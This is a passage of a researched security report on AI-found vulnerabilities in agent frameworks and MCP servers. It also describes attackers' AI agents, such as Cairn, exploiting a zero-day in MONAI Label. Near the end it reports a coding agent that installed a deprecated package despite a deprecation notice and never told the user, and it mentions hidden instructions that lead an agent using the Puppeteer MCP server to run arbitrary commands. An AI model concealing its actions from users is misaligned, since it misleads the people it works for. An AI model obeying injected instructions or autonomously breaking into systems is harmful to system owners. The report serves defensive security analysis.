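Trend Micro's *Introducing ÆSIR* describes a system that mostly searches the software used to build and run AI models. One component, MIMIR, follows reports of attacks and newly published flaws. The other, FENRIR, searches source code for similar mistakes.

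Trend Micro puts the total since mid-2025 at 21 CVEs. Its list has 21 entries but only 19 different CVE numbers, because two appear twice. Only two entries concern agents' tools. Both are command injection flaws in MCP servers, one for the Windows command line and one for the note-taking app Evernote. The other 19 entries are flaws in software from NVIDIA, Tencent and the MLflow project.

At least twelve of the 21 are deserialisation flaws. Deserialisation turns stored data back into objects a program can use, and some methods also run code hidden in the data. Several of these flaws are in functions that load saved models, so opening a malicious file could give an attacker control of the machine.

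NVIDIA's robotics software, Isaac GR00T, had one such flaw and a different one in its login check. NVIDIA released fixes in August 2025, but Trend Micro's researchers found weaknesses in them and directed FENRIR to search the updated code. They reported ways to bypass both fixes, and NVIDIA closed those bypasses in November.

### Familiar kinds of flaw

Four of the finders describe all their agent-framework flaws in enough detail to sort them. The table covers 47 flaws in OpenClaw and similar products.

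| Class of flaw | AISLE | Endor Labs | Praetorian | 360 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or faulty authentication and access control | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 21 |
| Path traversal and other access to files | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| SSRF | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Command injection and other ways to run code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Leaked information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Faulty checks on commands | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
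| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The first three rows make up 33 of the 47 flaws, or 70%. Only one flaw in the table, in a product called Nanobot, is labelled prompt injection. The total may count a flaw twice if two companies reported it. The finders chose the labels, so a flaw listed as a way to run code, for example, may have begun with a missing login check.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) found a similar pattern in OpenClaw reports in general. Of the 521 weaknesses it assigned to CWE categories, 184 (35.3%) concerned access control. The AI systems therefore seem to have found many more examples of mistakes that security researchers already understood, rather than a new kind of flaw.

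An older scanner might still have missed some of them, because no general rule specifies that a Twitch allowlist should control who can use the agent.

### How much did the AI do?

The companies divided the work between AI and people in different ways:

| Finder | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiack | Found and confirmed the token leak on a running copy | Reported it and helped with the fix; their part in the full attack is unclear |
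| AISLE | Discovered the flaws, according to Fort | Took credit as reporters or analysts; their exact part is unclear |
| 360 | Searched the code and found the flaws | Sorted and analysed the results; their part in confirmation is unclear |
| Praetorian | Found candidates, filtered them and wrote test attacks | Handled disclosure and checked fixes |
| depthfirst | Flagged the token leak | Found the second flaw and built the full attack |
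| Endor Labs | Traced input to the dangerous operation | Built a working attack for each of the seven flaws |
| Tencent | Searched the code and followed up related weaknesses | Chose the targets and set the standard for verification |
| Trend Micro | Flagged and ranked candidates | Chose the targets, confirmed the flaws and examined the fixes |

Ethiack has the strongest case that AI alone found a flaw, at least for the token leak. Branquinho says Hackian worked "fully autonomously" and gives the times when it started and when it confirmed the flaw. It is less clear who worked out how the attack could reach private installations, because Branquinho credits some steps to Hackian and others to "we".

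AISLE's claim is harder to assess. Fort says an autonomous system discovered, disclosed and fixed the 15 flaws, but the advisories he counts credit three named people. Those people may only have submitted what the system produced, or they may have steered it and rejected its mistakes.

If an advisory credits only people, readers can't tell from the credits whether those people used AI. For example, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative (2026) includes Peter Girnus and Demeng Chen in the credits for another OpenClaw advisory, about stored credentials exposed in a web address.

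Tencent presents its system as fully autonomous but also argues that expert judgement remains scarce. Its experts chose OpenClaw as the target because many companies had already built it into their systems. The 18 OpenClaw flaws came from repeatedly probing one type of protection, not from 18 separate scans. This makes it difficult to say what the system would have found without human direction.

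OpenClaw's maintainers also use Codex Security, an AI tool that finds and fixes flaws. OpenAI, where Steinberger now runs a team, gave it to the project. Steinberger says Codex Security, the rule-based scanners CodeQL and Semgrep, and the maintainers' own checks catch weak changes before they enter the code. He doesn't say how many flaws each caught, so Codex Security's contribution is unknown.

### What do the numbers measure?

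There is good evidence that the flaws are real. OpenClaw published advisories and fixes for those found by AISLE and Endor Labs, and Tencent says the maintainers of the affected projects confirmed all 33 flaws it reported. The companies' claims about their tools need more caution, because nearly all of these companies sell security products or services and can choose which successes to publicise. Fort and Tencent report the flaws that survived checking, but not how many false findings their systems produced.

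Benchmarks from the same companies have a similar weakness. Praetorian says its best configuration detected 70% of a set of known flaws. *Benchmarking Endor Labs AI SAST* (Johnson and Durieux, 2026) reports that, in a comparison Endor ran itself, Endor's scanner found 192 real vulnerabilities in eight projects, 2.6 times as many as frontier AI models.

The number of advisories also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. OpenClaw received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, and the maintainers closed 746 (57%) as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Steinberger says that researchers treat a CVE number for OpenClaw as a "career trophy", and that many reports complained only that the agent could run commands, which it is built to do. He has an interest in making the project look safe, and his figures don't separate reports produced by AI from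 those written by people.

The 360 Vulnerability Research Institute sees the 535 advisories as a sign of deep weaknesses in OpenClaw's design. Steinberger argues that public scrutiny made the software safer, and says fewer reports are coming in. Both can be right, since a badly protected program improves when people report its flaws and its maintainers fix them. Comparing OpenClaw's safety with another agent's would require similar searches of both, because an agent nobody has examined has no advisories.

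Steinberger also says that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and that most of the fixes protect against threats that arise only when several people share one. That makes some flaws less urgent for a person running an agent alone. But his point doesn't apply to the telephone and Twitch flaws, where the owner had restricted who could use the agent and OpenClaw let in others, or to the token leak, which worked against a single owner on a private computer.

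Severity labels don't show how many people a flaw affects either. One of the moderate-severity flaws AISLE found was a command injection in tooling for OpenClaw's maintainers, which ordinary users had little reason to run. The GitLab Advisory Database describes another OpenClaw flaw, in browser downloads. An attacker had to log in before exploiting it, and the agent's model had no tool that could trigger it.

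Fort acknowledges that OpenClaw was also an easy target because it was a few months old and few people had reviewed it, whereas experts had studied the encryption library OpenSSL for decades and run fuzzers on it for millions of hours of computer time. AISLE says the same system found 12 flaws with CVE numbers in OpenSSL. This is better evidence of the system's ability than the 15 flaws in OpenClaw, which mainly show how many basic checks were missing from software that people already trusted with their email and passwords.

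## Have attackers used AI to find and exploit unrecorded flaws?

Attackers have used AI to find and exploit an unrecorded flaw in at least one well-documented case. In September 2026, an attacker's AI agents found such a flaw in a medical-imaging application and used it to take control of a university's server. Google described another probable case in May, in which a criminal group had prepared an attack on a system administration tool. Neither target was an AI agent. Several other AI-run attacks relied on weak passwords or flaws that were already public.

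### The attack on MONAI Label

MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. It is an AI application but not an agent, because no language model chooses its actions.

Amazon's threat intelligence team published its account of the attack on 20 November 2026. The attacker's agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework used for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points). Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* notes that Cairn's developer describes it more broadly, as an engine that searches for a path from a starting point to a goal. The user states both in plain language, and Cairn coordinates several agents to find the path. In this case, the starting point was a list of network addresses at East Asian universities outside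 mainland China, and the goal was to "obtain shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine.

The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. For nearly a full day of that time, the agents got nowhere.

At one university, they found a Redis database that accepted connections without a login. They spent about 16 hours and 148 actions trying to use that access to take control of the machine. They tried several techniques on the database, and tried to exploit a neighbouring service with Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library that has been public since 2021. They then used an SSRF flaw in another database on the same machine to map the internal network, and tried passwords on the services there, but none of this gave them a shell.

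At another university, the agents compiled about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites, archived pages and research papers. They spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations on a GPU server and other systems, including the campus portal, but this also failed.

The third target was a server running MONAI Label. The agents identified the software, mapped its interface (the set of requests it accepts) and found a feature for uploading files. They tested one of the feature's fields for path traversal and found it vulnerable. About 11 minutes after they started mapping the interface, they were writing files to places on the server where outsiders should not be able to write.

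The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) explains the flaw in MONAI Label. The caller supplies an identifier for each uploaded image or label, and the server adds it to the path of its storage folder without checking that the result is still inside that folder. The file-reading server described at the start has the same flaw, but here the attacker can write files instead of reading them. MONAI Label's login is also off by default, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could exploit the flaw.

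Writing a file does not by itself give an attacker control of a machine. In a separate session, the agents used the flaw to plant code where the server would later run it, then used one of the application's own features to make it run. The code connected back to the attacker with root rights. The title of IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* is therefore misleading, because the 11 minutes cover only the steps up to writing files. The same attack might not give root access on other MONAI Label servers, since that depends on how the owner runs the server and what its account is allowed to do.

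The operator chose the targets and the goal and left the methods to the agents. In one later session, the operator stepped in and gave the agents a tunnel into the network of a second university, which ran the same software. The operator then directed them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the attacker had used the same flaw to break into that network but has not confirmed it.

### How good is Amazon's evidence?

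On 10 September, Amazon's investigators found the operator's Cairn control panel on the open internet without a password. It held the operator's prompts, the agents' settings and a history of what the agents had done. Investigators usually have to reconstruct an attack from traces on the victim's machines, but here they could read the attacker's own records. Those records are much better evidence that the agents chose their own methods than the speed or style of an attack would be.

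Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* quotes Amazon's reasons: there was no fix, bug report, advisory or earlier mention in a vulnerability database. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, writes more cautiously that the agents "possibly" discovered one. The lack of public records makes it unlikely that the agents' model was drawing on a published description, as the models may have done in Forescout's OpenNDS test, but it can't show whether somebody else already knew of the flaw privately. MONAI Label's maintainers have since confirmed the flaw.

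The case shows that attackers' agents can keep working through a list of targets after many hours of failure, without a person deciding what to try next, and recognise an unrecorded flaw when they reach one. It doesn't show that they can find flaws that people can't, because finding this one did not require unusual skill. Path traversal is an old type of flaw, a human tester would often check an upload feature for it, and the newest release of MONAI Label at the time dated from 2024.

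The evidence about who carried out the attack is weaker. Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker is linked to China, because the prompts were in Simplified Chinese, the timestamps used China Standard Time, and the universities could plausibly interest China. But many people write Simplified Chinese, and anyone can change a computer's time zone. Amazon did not link the attack to a named group or establish that a government was behind it.

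### The 71 days before the advisory

| Date in 2026 | Days since the attacks began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 0 | The agents began attacking universities |
| 10 September | 2 | Amazon found the Cairn control panel |
| 19 October | 41 | MONAI Label's maintainers added a fix to the public source code |
| 18 November | 71 | The maintainers published a security advisory, with no fixed version to install |
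| 20 November | 73 | Amazon published its report |
| 22 November | 75 | The maintainers released the fixed version, 0.8.6 |
| 23 November | 76 | CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue |
| 26 November | 79 | US federal agencies reached their deadline for fixing it |

Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) gives the dates of the advisory and the fixed version. Constantin's *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (2026) gives the dates of the first attacks, Amazon's discovery and CISA's listing.

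The attacker therefore had a working method for about ten weeks before the maintainers warned the public. The CVE record, CVE-2026-133968, appeared in the same week as the advisory and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. The advisory still showed no CVE number for a few days (the next section covers such delays).

An embargo protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. In this case, at least one attacker already had it. Agents had also found it in about 11 minutes with a framework that anyone can download, so other attackers could have done the same. Two companies' AI systems found the same OpenClaw flaw in one month, which is further evidence that different parties do find the same flaws.

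Publishing the fix created another risk. The fix makes the server check that each upload stays inside the approved folders and reject names that are empty or begin with a dot. Because MONAI Label is open source, anyone could read those changes from 19 October and work out what the old code had failed to check. The packaged version didn't include the fix until 22 November, so for 34 days attackers could study the fix while most users couldn't easily install it.

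They could still have protected themselves by turning on the login, blocking access from untrusted networks and running the server under an account with few rights. But until the advisory appeared, they had no particular reason to do so for this program. The maintainers also advise anyone whose old server was reachable from an untrusted network to look for suspicious file changes before putting it back into service. The new version fixes the flaw but does not necessarily remove anything an intruder planted.

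CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue one day after the fixed version came out, and agencies then had three days to act. CISA could not have added it much earlier, because a flaw needs a CVE number to be listed and this one's CVE record did not appear until the week of the advisory.

### Google's two-factor case

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported its case in May 2026. A criminal group had a working exploit for a popular open-source tool for managing systems through a web page. The exploit would have let attackers with a valid username and password bypass two-factor authentication, a second identity check that helps protect an account when its password is stolen.

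According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, the flaw came from a hard-coded trust assumption that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Google did not publish the code, so the following example of how such a flaw could work is invented. A programmer might write the tool to skip the second login check for any request that appears to come from another part of the same system. An outsider who can make a request look that way would then need only a password to get in.

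The Next Web contrasts this flaw with a memory error or a failure to clean up input. Like the missing ownership check in the invented document server, it is the kind of mistake that a fuzzer would miss and a language model could notice, although people find such mistakes too.

Google based its judgement that AI was involved on the exploit script, which had three features typical of a language model's output:

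- It contained explanatory comments of the kind found in teaching material.
- It had the clean, regular formatting of a textbook example in Python.
- It included a made-up CVSS severity score.

The score is the strongest of these signs. The flaw had not been published, so there was no official score to copy, and an attacker would gain nothing by inventing one. A model trained on many published exploits might add a score because they often include one. Google does not believe that its model, Gemini, wrote the script.

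The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Google is highly confident that the attackers used a model both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The features of the script are better evidence that a model helped exploit the flaw than that it found it. Someone who had found the flaw by hand could have described it to a model, asked for a script and received the same comments and false score. The type of flaw makes AI discovery more plausible but doesn't prove it. Google may have other evidence, since its report also draws on the company's own investigations and on incident response by Mandiant, its security consultancy.

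Outsiders can't easily check Google's account because, as Verdict notes, Google named neither the tool nor the criminal group. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw before the group could carry out its planned mass attack. The case is therefore good evidence that criminals used AI to prepare a zero-day attack, but not that the attack succeeded.

John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Help Net Security that extortionists have to keep changing targets, which makes it hard to keep using a zero-day for long. He said their best option is to use it quickly, on many victims at once. The universities' attacker instead went through a short list of chosen targets.

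### Other attacks with Cairn

Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attackers using Cairn on real targets. Help Net Security summarises the other three accounts:

- **Gambit Security** traced attacks on online retailers through a server that the attacker used to prepare them. The operator combined Cairn with two other open-source agent systems, Hermes and Strix, compromised at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 records of payment cards that had not expired.
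- **NorForge** found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels in October and tied them to three groups of attackers seeking money. The largest group, whose members spoke Chinese, ran more than 1,100 attack projects, mostly against targets in the United States, Japan and Australia.
- **Palo Alto Networks** described a suspected China-linked attacker that ran 25 Cairn operations against semiconductor companies, defence companies and civil society organisations, and broke into ten of them.

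A tool can be very useful to a thief even if it is mediocre at finding zero-days. Strix, for example, missed the phpIPAM flaw in the test described earlier.

About one in ten of the tasks NorForge examined reached its goal, and the successful ones took just under 23 hours on average. A human attacker might give up at that success rate, but an operator who can leave agents running needs far less patience, as the universities case shows, and can accept many failures for each success.

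Most of these break-ins do not seem to have required a zero-day. Palo Alto Networks found that the attacker it tracked mostly exploited weak credentials, ways around a login and old CVEs. It recommends regular updates and fewer systems exposed to the internet. Gambit argues that fast updates are no longer enough and advises companies to prove they can restore their most important systems during an attack. Amazon advises companies to automate their first response, because agents can act faster than people can review alerts.

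CJ Moses, who heads security at Amazon Integrated Security, reports that attackers also ran campaigns on a similar open-source framework called ARTEX. Between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents sent Amazon's decoy systems requests that contained the agents' working memory from real campaigns. Google's analysts say some attackers are experimenting with frameworks they built themselves.

### AI and flaws that are already public

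An attacker who uses a published flaw doesn't need to discover it, but must find systems that still have it, get or write an exploit, and run it. AI agents can do much of this work.

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the aliases knaithe and KnYuan. The attacker ran a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent and sent it instructions over Telegram. The agent searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, looked for exploit tools and started attacks by itself. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the agent searched GitHub for newly popular proofs of concept, programs that demonstrate a published flaw.

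One of its targets was Langflow, a framework for building agents. The agent tried and failed to exploit CVE-2026-33017, a published vulnerability different from the flaw Tencent's system found in Langflow.

The automated search worked better than the attacks. Most of the systems the agent examined did not respond, but it identified three that were running vulnerable versions and tried to exploit them. Unit 42, quoted in Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*, estimates that the agent did in minutes what would take hundreds of hours of manual target analysis.

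Across all automated and manual attempts, Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker stole data from three Citrix NetScaler systems, which manage network traffic, and ran commands on 11 servers hosting Marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to manual exploitation. Andy Piazza, the team's senior director of threat intelligence, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of the attacker's campaigns. The results support his point much more for finding targets than for breaking into them.

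By November, Google was reporting more success by attackers. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that an AI framework had turned flaws into working attacks by itself in real operations. Both criminals and the skilled, persistent groups that often work for governments were using systems of several agents to get through the stages of a break-in faster.

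### How soon do attacks follow disclosure?

Amazon has measured the gap for several flaws with its decoy systems. Attackers cannot tell these systems from real ones, so their first attempts leave a dated record. Moses summarises two cases that show how short the gap can be:

| Flaw | Public disclosure | First attempts that Amazon reports |
|---|---|---|
| React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) | 3 December 2025 | Within hours, by groups linked to China |
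| PHP2Shell (CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619) | 21 October 2026 | 17 October 2026, four days before disclosure |

Because many owners are slow to update, an attacker who starts within hours has weeks in which many systems are still vulnerable.

The PHP2Shell attempt came while the flaw was still under embargo, so an attacker can try to exploit a flaw before it is publicly recorded, even when the people fixing it already know about it. Decoy systems record only the attacks that reach them, so someone may have attacked other systems earlier.

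Neither case is evidence that AI closed the gap. In its summaries, Amazon does not credit AI with finding or exploiting these flaws, and attackers can share an exploit or write one by hand within hours. To show that AI made the difference, investigators would need records like Cairn's, which document each step the agents took.

React2Shell and PHP2Shell are flaws in general web software, but the same delay matters to people who run agent frameworks, because the attacker Unit 42 followed was already looking for new exploit code and trying it on Langflow.

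### Were any of the targets AI agents?

The cases differ in whether the target was agent software, whether the flaw was already public and what the AI did.

| Target | Is it agent software? | Was the flaw already public? | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONAI Label | No, an AI application for medical images | No | Found and exploited the flaw | Root access to one university server |
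| Unnamed administration tool | No | No | Probably wrote the exploit, and may have found the flaw | Google and the maker acted before the planned mass attack |
| Langflow | Yes, a framework for building agents | Yes | Attempted the attack | Failed |
| Marimo servers | No, a tool for running Python code | Yes | Searched for targets in the wider campaign | The attacker ran commands on 11 servers |

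None of these cases is a confirmed attack on an agent framework through a flaw that AI had found. AI found the flaw in the MONAI Label case, but the target was not an agent. The Langflow attack did target agent software, but it used a flaw that was already public, and it failed.

Attackers have also reached software close to agents without using a flaw of this kind. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP broke into several GitHub repositories, including some connected with LiteLLM, a library that many programs use to communicate with different AI providers. According to Help Net Security, the group planted a program that stole cloud keys and other credentials. The same campaign affected Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, which put some organisations that used it at risk.

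The difference between MONAI Label and an agent's tools may not matter much to an attacker. MONAI Label, a medical-imaging server, accepted a file name from outside, added it to a folder name without checking it, and did not require a login. The ToFu and Knostic studies found similar weaknesses in MCP servers. An agent trying to get a shell could test an exposed MCP server the same way it tested MONAI Label. Many MCP servers would give it less to attack, because they run on a private computer or can access only unimportant files.

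The known cases probably give a poor picture of how often attackers use AI to find and exploit unrecorded flaws. Amazon could study the MONAI Label attack in detail only because the operator had left the control panel open, and NorForge's findings also came from exposed panels. Gambit worked from a server that the attacker had used. In Google's case, the criminals' script still contained comments written by a model and a score it had invented. If an attacker protects the panel and cleans up the script, the attack looks like any other zero-day attack, and investigators may have no way to tell that AI found the flaw.

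## Why do scanners that match CVE records miss these flaws?

A scanner that matches CVE records can flag a flaw only if someone has published a record of it, the record lists the right versions, and the scanner has detected the software on the machine. The slogan "nothing to scan for" describes only the first kind of failure, a missing record. In 2026, researchers documented all three kinds in agent software, and some of the flaws were already public or had a CVE number.

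### A fix without a record

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent made by the company Anomaly. It has more than 218,000 GitHub stars (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). It can connect to MCP servers on other people's machines, some of which require the developer to sign in.

The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes a flaw in that step. The remote server supplies the web address of a login page, and OpenCode opens it in the developer's browser. On Windows, OpenCode used a package called open, which inserted the address into a command for PowerShell, the Windows command shell, without escaping special characters. A malicious server could put a command in the address, and it would run with the developer's rights. The flaw doesn't affect macOS or Linux, where OpenCode doesn't pass the address through a shell.

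The security company Pillar Security found the flaw and reported it privately on 29 August 2026. Suppose a company runs a catalogue-matching scanner every night on a Windows laptop with a vulnerable copy of OpenCode:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Scanner's result for this flaw | What the owner could learn elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August | Pillar reported the flaw to Anomaly | No alert | Nothing |
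| 28 September | Anomaly released version 1.18.33 with a fix | No alert | That a routine update was available |
| 19 October | Pillar published its findings | No alert | The affected versions (1.0.137 to 1.18.32) and the remedy |
| 22 October | The Hacker News reported that the flaw had no CVE number or advisory | No alert | The same |

Silence during the first month is normal under an embargo, but the silence of the next three weeks is harder to defend. OpenCode's code is public, so from 28 September an attacker could compare the old and new versions, as attackers could with MONAI Label's fix. Users had less information, because Anomaly described the change as a refactor (a reorganisation of code) and did not mention security in the release notes. After 19 October, anyone who read Pillar's report knew which versions were dangerous, but the scanner still had no record to compare them with.

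Owners who install every update were safe from 28 September without a scanner, but those who wait for an alert before updating were still exposed. Anomaly had published advisories for other OpenCode flaws in 2026, including one it fixed in August. A company that updated because of the advisory for that flaw and then waited for the next advisory could have kept a vulnerable version indefinitely.

In 2023, somebody reported the helper package's handling of addresses on Windows as a command injection risk. Its maintainers fixed the problem in version 11, but OpenCode stayed on an older release. If the flaw had been given a CVE record, dependency scanners could have flagged OpenCode before Pillar examined it, along with other programs that used the old release.

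Anomaly's security policy places MCP servers that a user configures "outside our trust boundary", and the company gave a similar reason when Pillar asked it to request a CVE number. The argument is reasonable for a server that runs on the developer's computer, because that server can already run code there. It is weaker for a remote server, which should only be able to send messages back. After a developer adds an honest remote server, its owner can also change or an attacker can take it over. An almost identical flaw to OpenCode's, in mcp-remote, did receive a CVE number, CVE-2025-6514.

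Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8, which looks high because the attacker must control a server that the developer has added, and the developer must start the sign-in.

Scanners can still match a flaw that developers fix quietly if it has a CVE record. In January 2026, Security.NL's *Lek in OpenCode laat websites willekeurige code op systeem gebruikers uitvoeren* described an OpenCode flaw that let any website run code on a user's computer. The researcher Vladimir Panteleev said the developers had patched it silently. Scanners could still look for the flaw because it had a CVE number, CVE-2026-22812.

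### Flaws that nobody will fix

OpenCode's users at least had a safe version to install. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a study of unmaintained MCP servers by the research team Glow Labs. The team found four high-severity flaws in reference servers that Anthropic had published and later retired. None of the four has a CVE number.

The most serious flaw is in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser through a program called Puppeteer. Hidden instructions can lead the agent to start another program instead of the browser and run any command the attacker chooses. The developer has approved only web browsing, but the agent's software allows the command under that approval.

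The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope. They had archived the repository in May 2025 and would not release a fix from it. They offered to consider marking the package as deprecated on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, but users can still install a deprecated package. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used the flaws.

The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. This figure doesn't measure how many people are at risk, because it includes packages without the four flaws and may include many downloads by the same person or automated system.

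AI agents are part of the reason people still install these servers. Glow Labs studied transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the package name from its model's training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package by name. In one session, the agent chose an old GitHub server over the one GitHub maintains. Because Glow Labs looked only at sessions involving a deprecated server, the 98% doesn't show how often agents install or suggest one. Checking a package first doesn't always prevent the mistake. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, described a session in which an agent looked up a package, received a deprecation notice, installed it anyway and never told the user.

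Unfixed flaws can get CVE numbers, so the lack of a fix does not explain why these flaws have none. A CVE record would be useful even without a safe version to recommend, because it could include advice to remove the server. Owners would still need a scanner that could detect the server.

### Servers that no inventory lists

Most software projects list the packages they need in a dependency file. A dependency scanner reads that file and looks up each package in its database.

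MCP servers often reach a computer another way, through a package runner named in the agent's settings. A package runner, such as npx for JavaScript or uvx for Python, downloads a package and starts it in one step. As Zorz explains, this leaves three common security products with little to go on:

- A dependency scanner has no file to read, because the server isn't part of the developer's project.
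- A software inventory doesn't list the server, because nobody installed it as an application.
- Endpoint security software sees a trusted program fetching a public package at the agent's request, which looks routine.

A network scanner may also miss these flaws, because many MCP servers exchange messages with an agent on the same computer and never open a connection that a scanner could find from outside.

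Even if the Puppeteer flaw had a CVE record with the correct package name and every affected version, a company that scanned only its projects' dependency files would get no alert. The scanner would also have to read the agents' settings, which may be in several places. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) recommends collecting these settings from each user's own folders, shared projects and the company's centrally managed configuration. It also recommends recording every server's command, version and connection type, and treating any server missing from an approved list as a finding.

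That gives a company a list of the servers its agents start. It doesn't necessarily list the packages those servers load.

### One version number, fifteen sets of packages

Pinning a program means specifying its exact version so that it doesn't change unless its owner decides to change it. James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight examined a pinned MCP server on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. Over five weeks in which nobody changed its settings, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*.

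The settings pinned the version of the server's own package but not the versions of the roughly 60 packages it depends on. The project had a lock file, which lists each dependency's exact version and a hash that changes if anyone alters the package, but the package runner, uvx, ignored it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose from the versions the public registry offered that day. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including its cryptography library and the software kit that implements MCP.

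Most starts reused an environment that uvx had already built. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, but the cache held only 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days.

A scanner can be wrong even if it finds the server. The settings list one version that never changes, and the lock file may list packages that the computer isn't running. Scanning the installed packages gives the right answer at the time, but uvx may build a different set two days later. A malicious release may be available for only minutes or hours, so a server could load it and replace it between two weekly scans. In one week, this workstation's servers connected over 1,600 times to 11 systems that administrators use, including the firewall, so a malicious dependency would have had many targets.

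The workstation was not unusual. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab, and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them fetched dependencies from a public registry. Some fetched them every time the server started, and others whenever someone installed the server or built its container image. Lagermann said every administrator he had talked to used at least one such server, though he did not say how many administrators that was.

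Corelight then tested a remedy on five servers. It pinned each one to an exact revision of its code, installed it once from its lock file, turned off update checks and started the installed copy directly. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the list from the first day.

Freezing a server's packages can keep out a malicious release, but it also keeps out fixes, and the packages can be out of date from the start. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were important for security.

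Catalogue matching works better on a frozen server because the scanner can check the same list of packages against new records every night. It is also more necessary, because the server no longer receives fixes by accident. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains every night and updates any affected package the next morning. This protects against published flaws, but an unrecorded flaw in a frozen package stays until someone finds and records it.

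Pins can also fail because of a flaw in the agent. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) covers Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers at the company AIR found in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These agents can pin a plugin to the exact revision a reviewer approved. All four requested that revision but did not check that they had received it, so an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code. An inventory would still show the approved revision.

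In three of the agents, the substitution worked only if the repository host allowed a branch (a named line of development) to have a name that looks like a revision's fingerprint. Bitbucket allows such names, but GitHub does not. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. By mid-September, Microsoft had not released a fix, and Google had retired Gemini CLI without fixing it.

### A record with the wrong versions

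Langflow, a framework for building agents, had a CVE record for its login flaw, but the record gave users false reassurance. Langflow's automatic login makes every visitor a superuser, with full control, without asking for a password. It was meant for development but was on by default.

On 2 July 2026, IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* warned that anyone with network access to a Langflow server could get a superuser token that lasted a year. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, assigned the flaw CVE-2026-9103 and a score of 9.8. It listed versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected and told users to install 1.10.1.

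If an owner installed the Langflow version that IBM recommended in July on the day IBM recommended it, and kept the default settings, a scanner that compared the installed version with the CVE record would have reported no problem with the login. On 28 October, 118 days later, IBM published another bulletin. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes the bulletin's description of one flaw as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". Every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 was vulnerable, including the one recommended in July. According to Trent, the earlier fixes had shortened the life of the tokens but still let anonymous visitors get them.

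The flaw now has a second CVE number, CVE-2026-93680. Only version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, fixes it. That version turns off the automatic login by default. Version 1.12.8 came out the same day but is still vulnerable, so owners who updated to the newest release of the older 1.12 line got no protection.

The scanner correctly compared the version with the record, but the record was wrong about which versions were safe. A tester could have discovered the mistake in July by opening the login page of an updated server without a password.

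Some owners had a particular reason to trust version 1.10.1. On the same day in July, IBM (2026) published a bulletin that also named 1.10.1 as the fix for CVE-2026-9198, in which an attacker used the automatic login to get a token and then ran code on the server. CISA added that flaw to its KEV catalogue in August. Owners who responded by installing the recommended version still had an open login.

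The October flaws were not in the KEV catalogue at the end of that month. Metasploit, a public collection of attack and testing tools, already had a module that used the login flaw to connect to a server and list its MCP tools. The module's developer listed the affected versions as 1.5.0 to 1.11.4, a narrower range than IBM's. A company that relied on the module's range would have considered version 1.12.8 safe.

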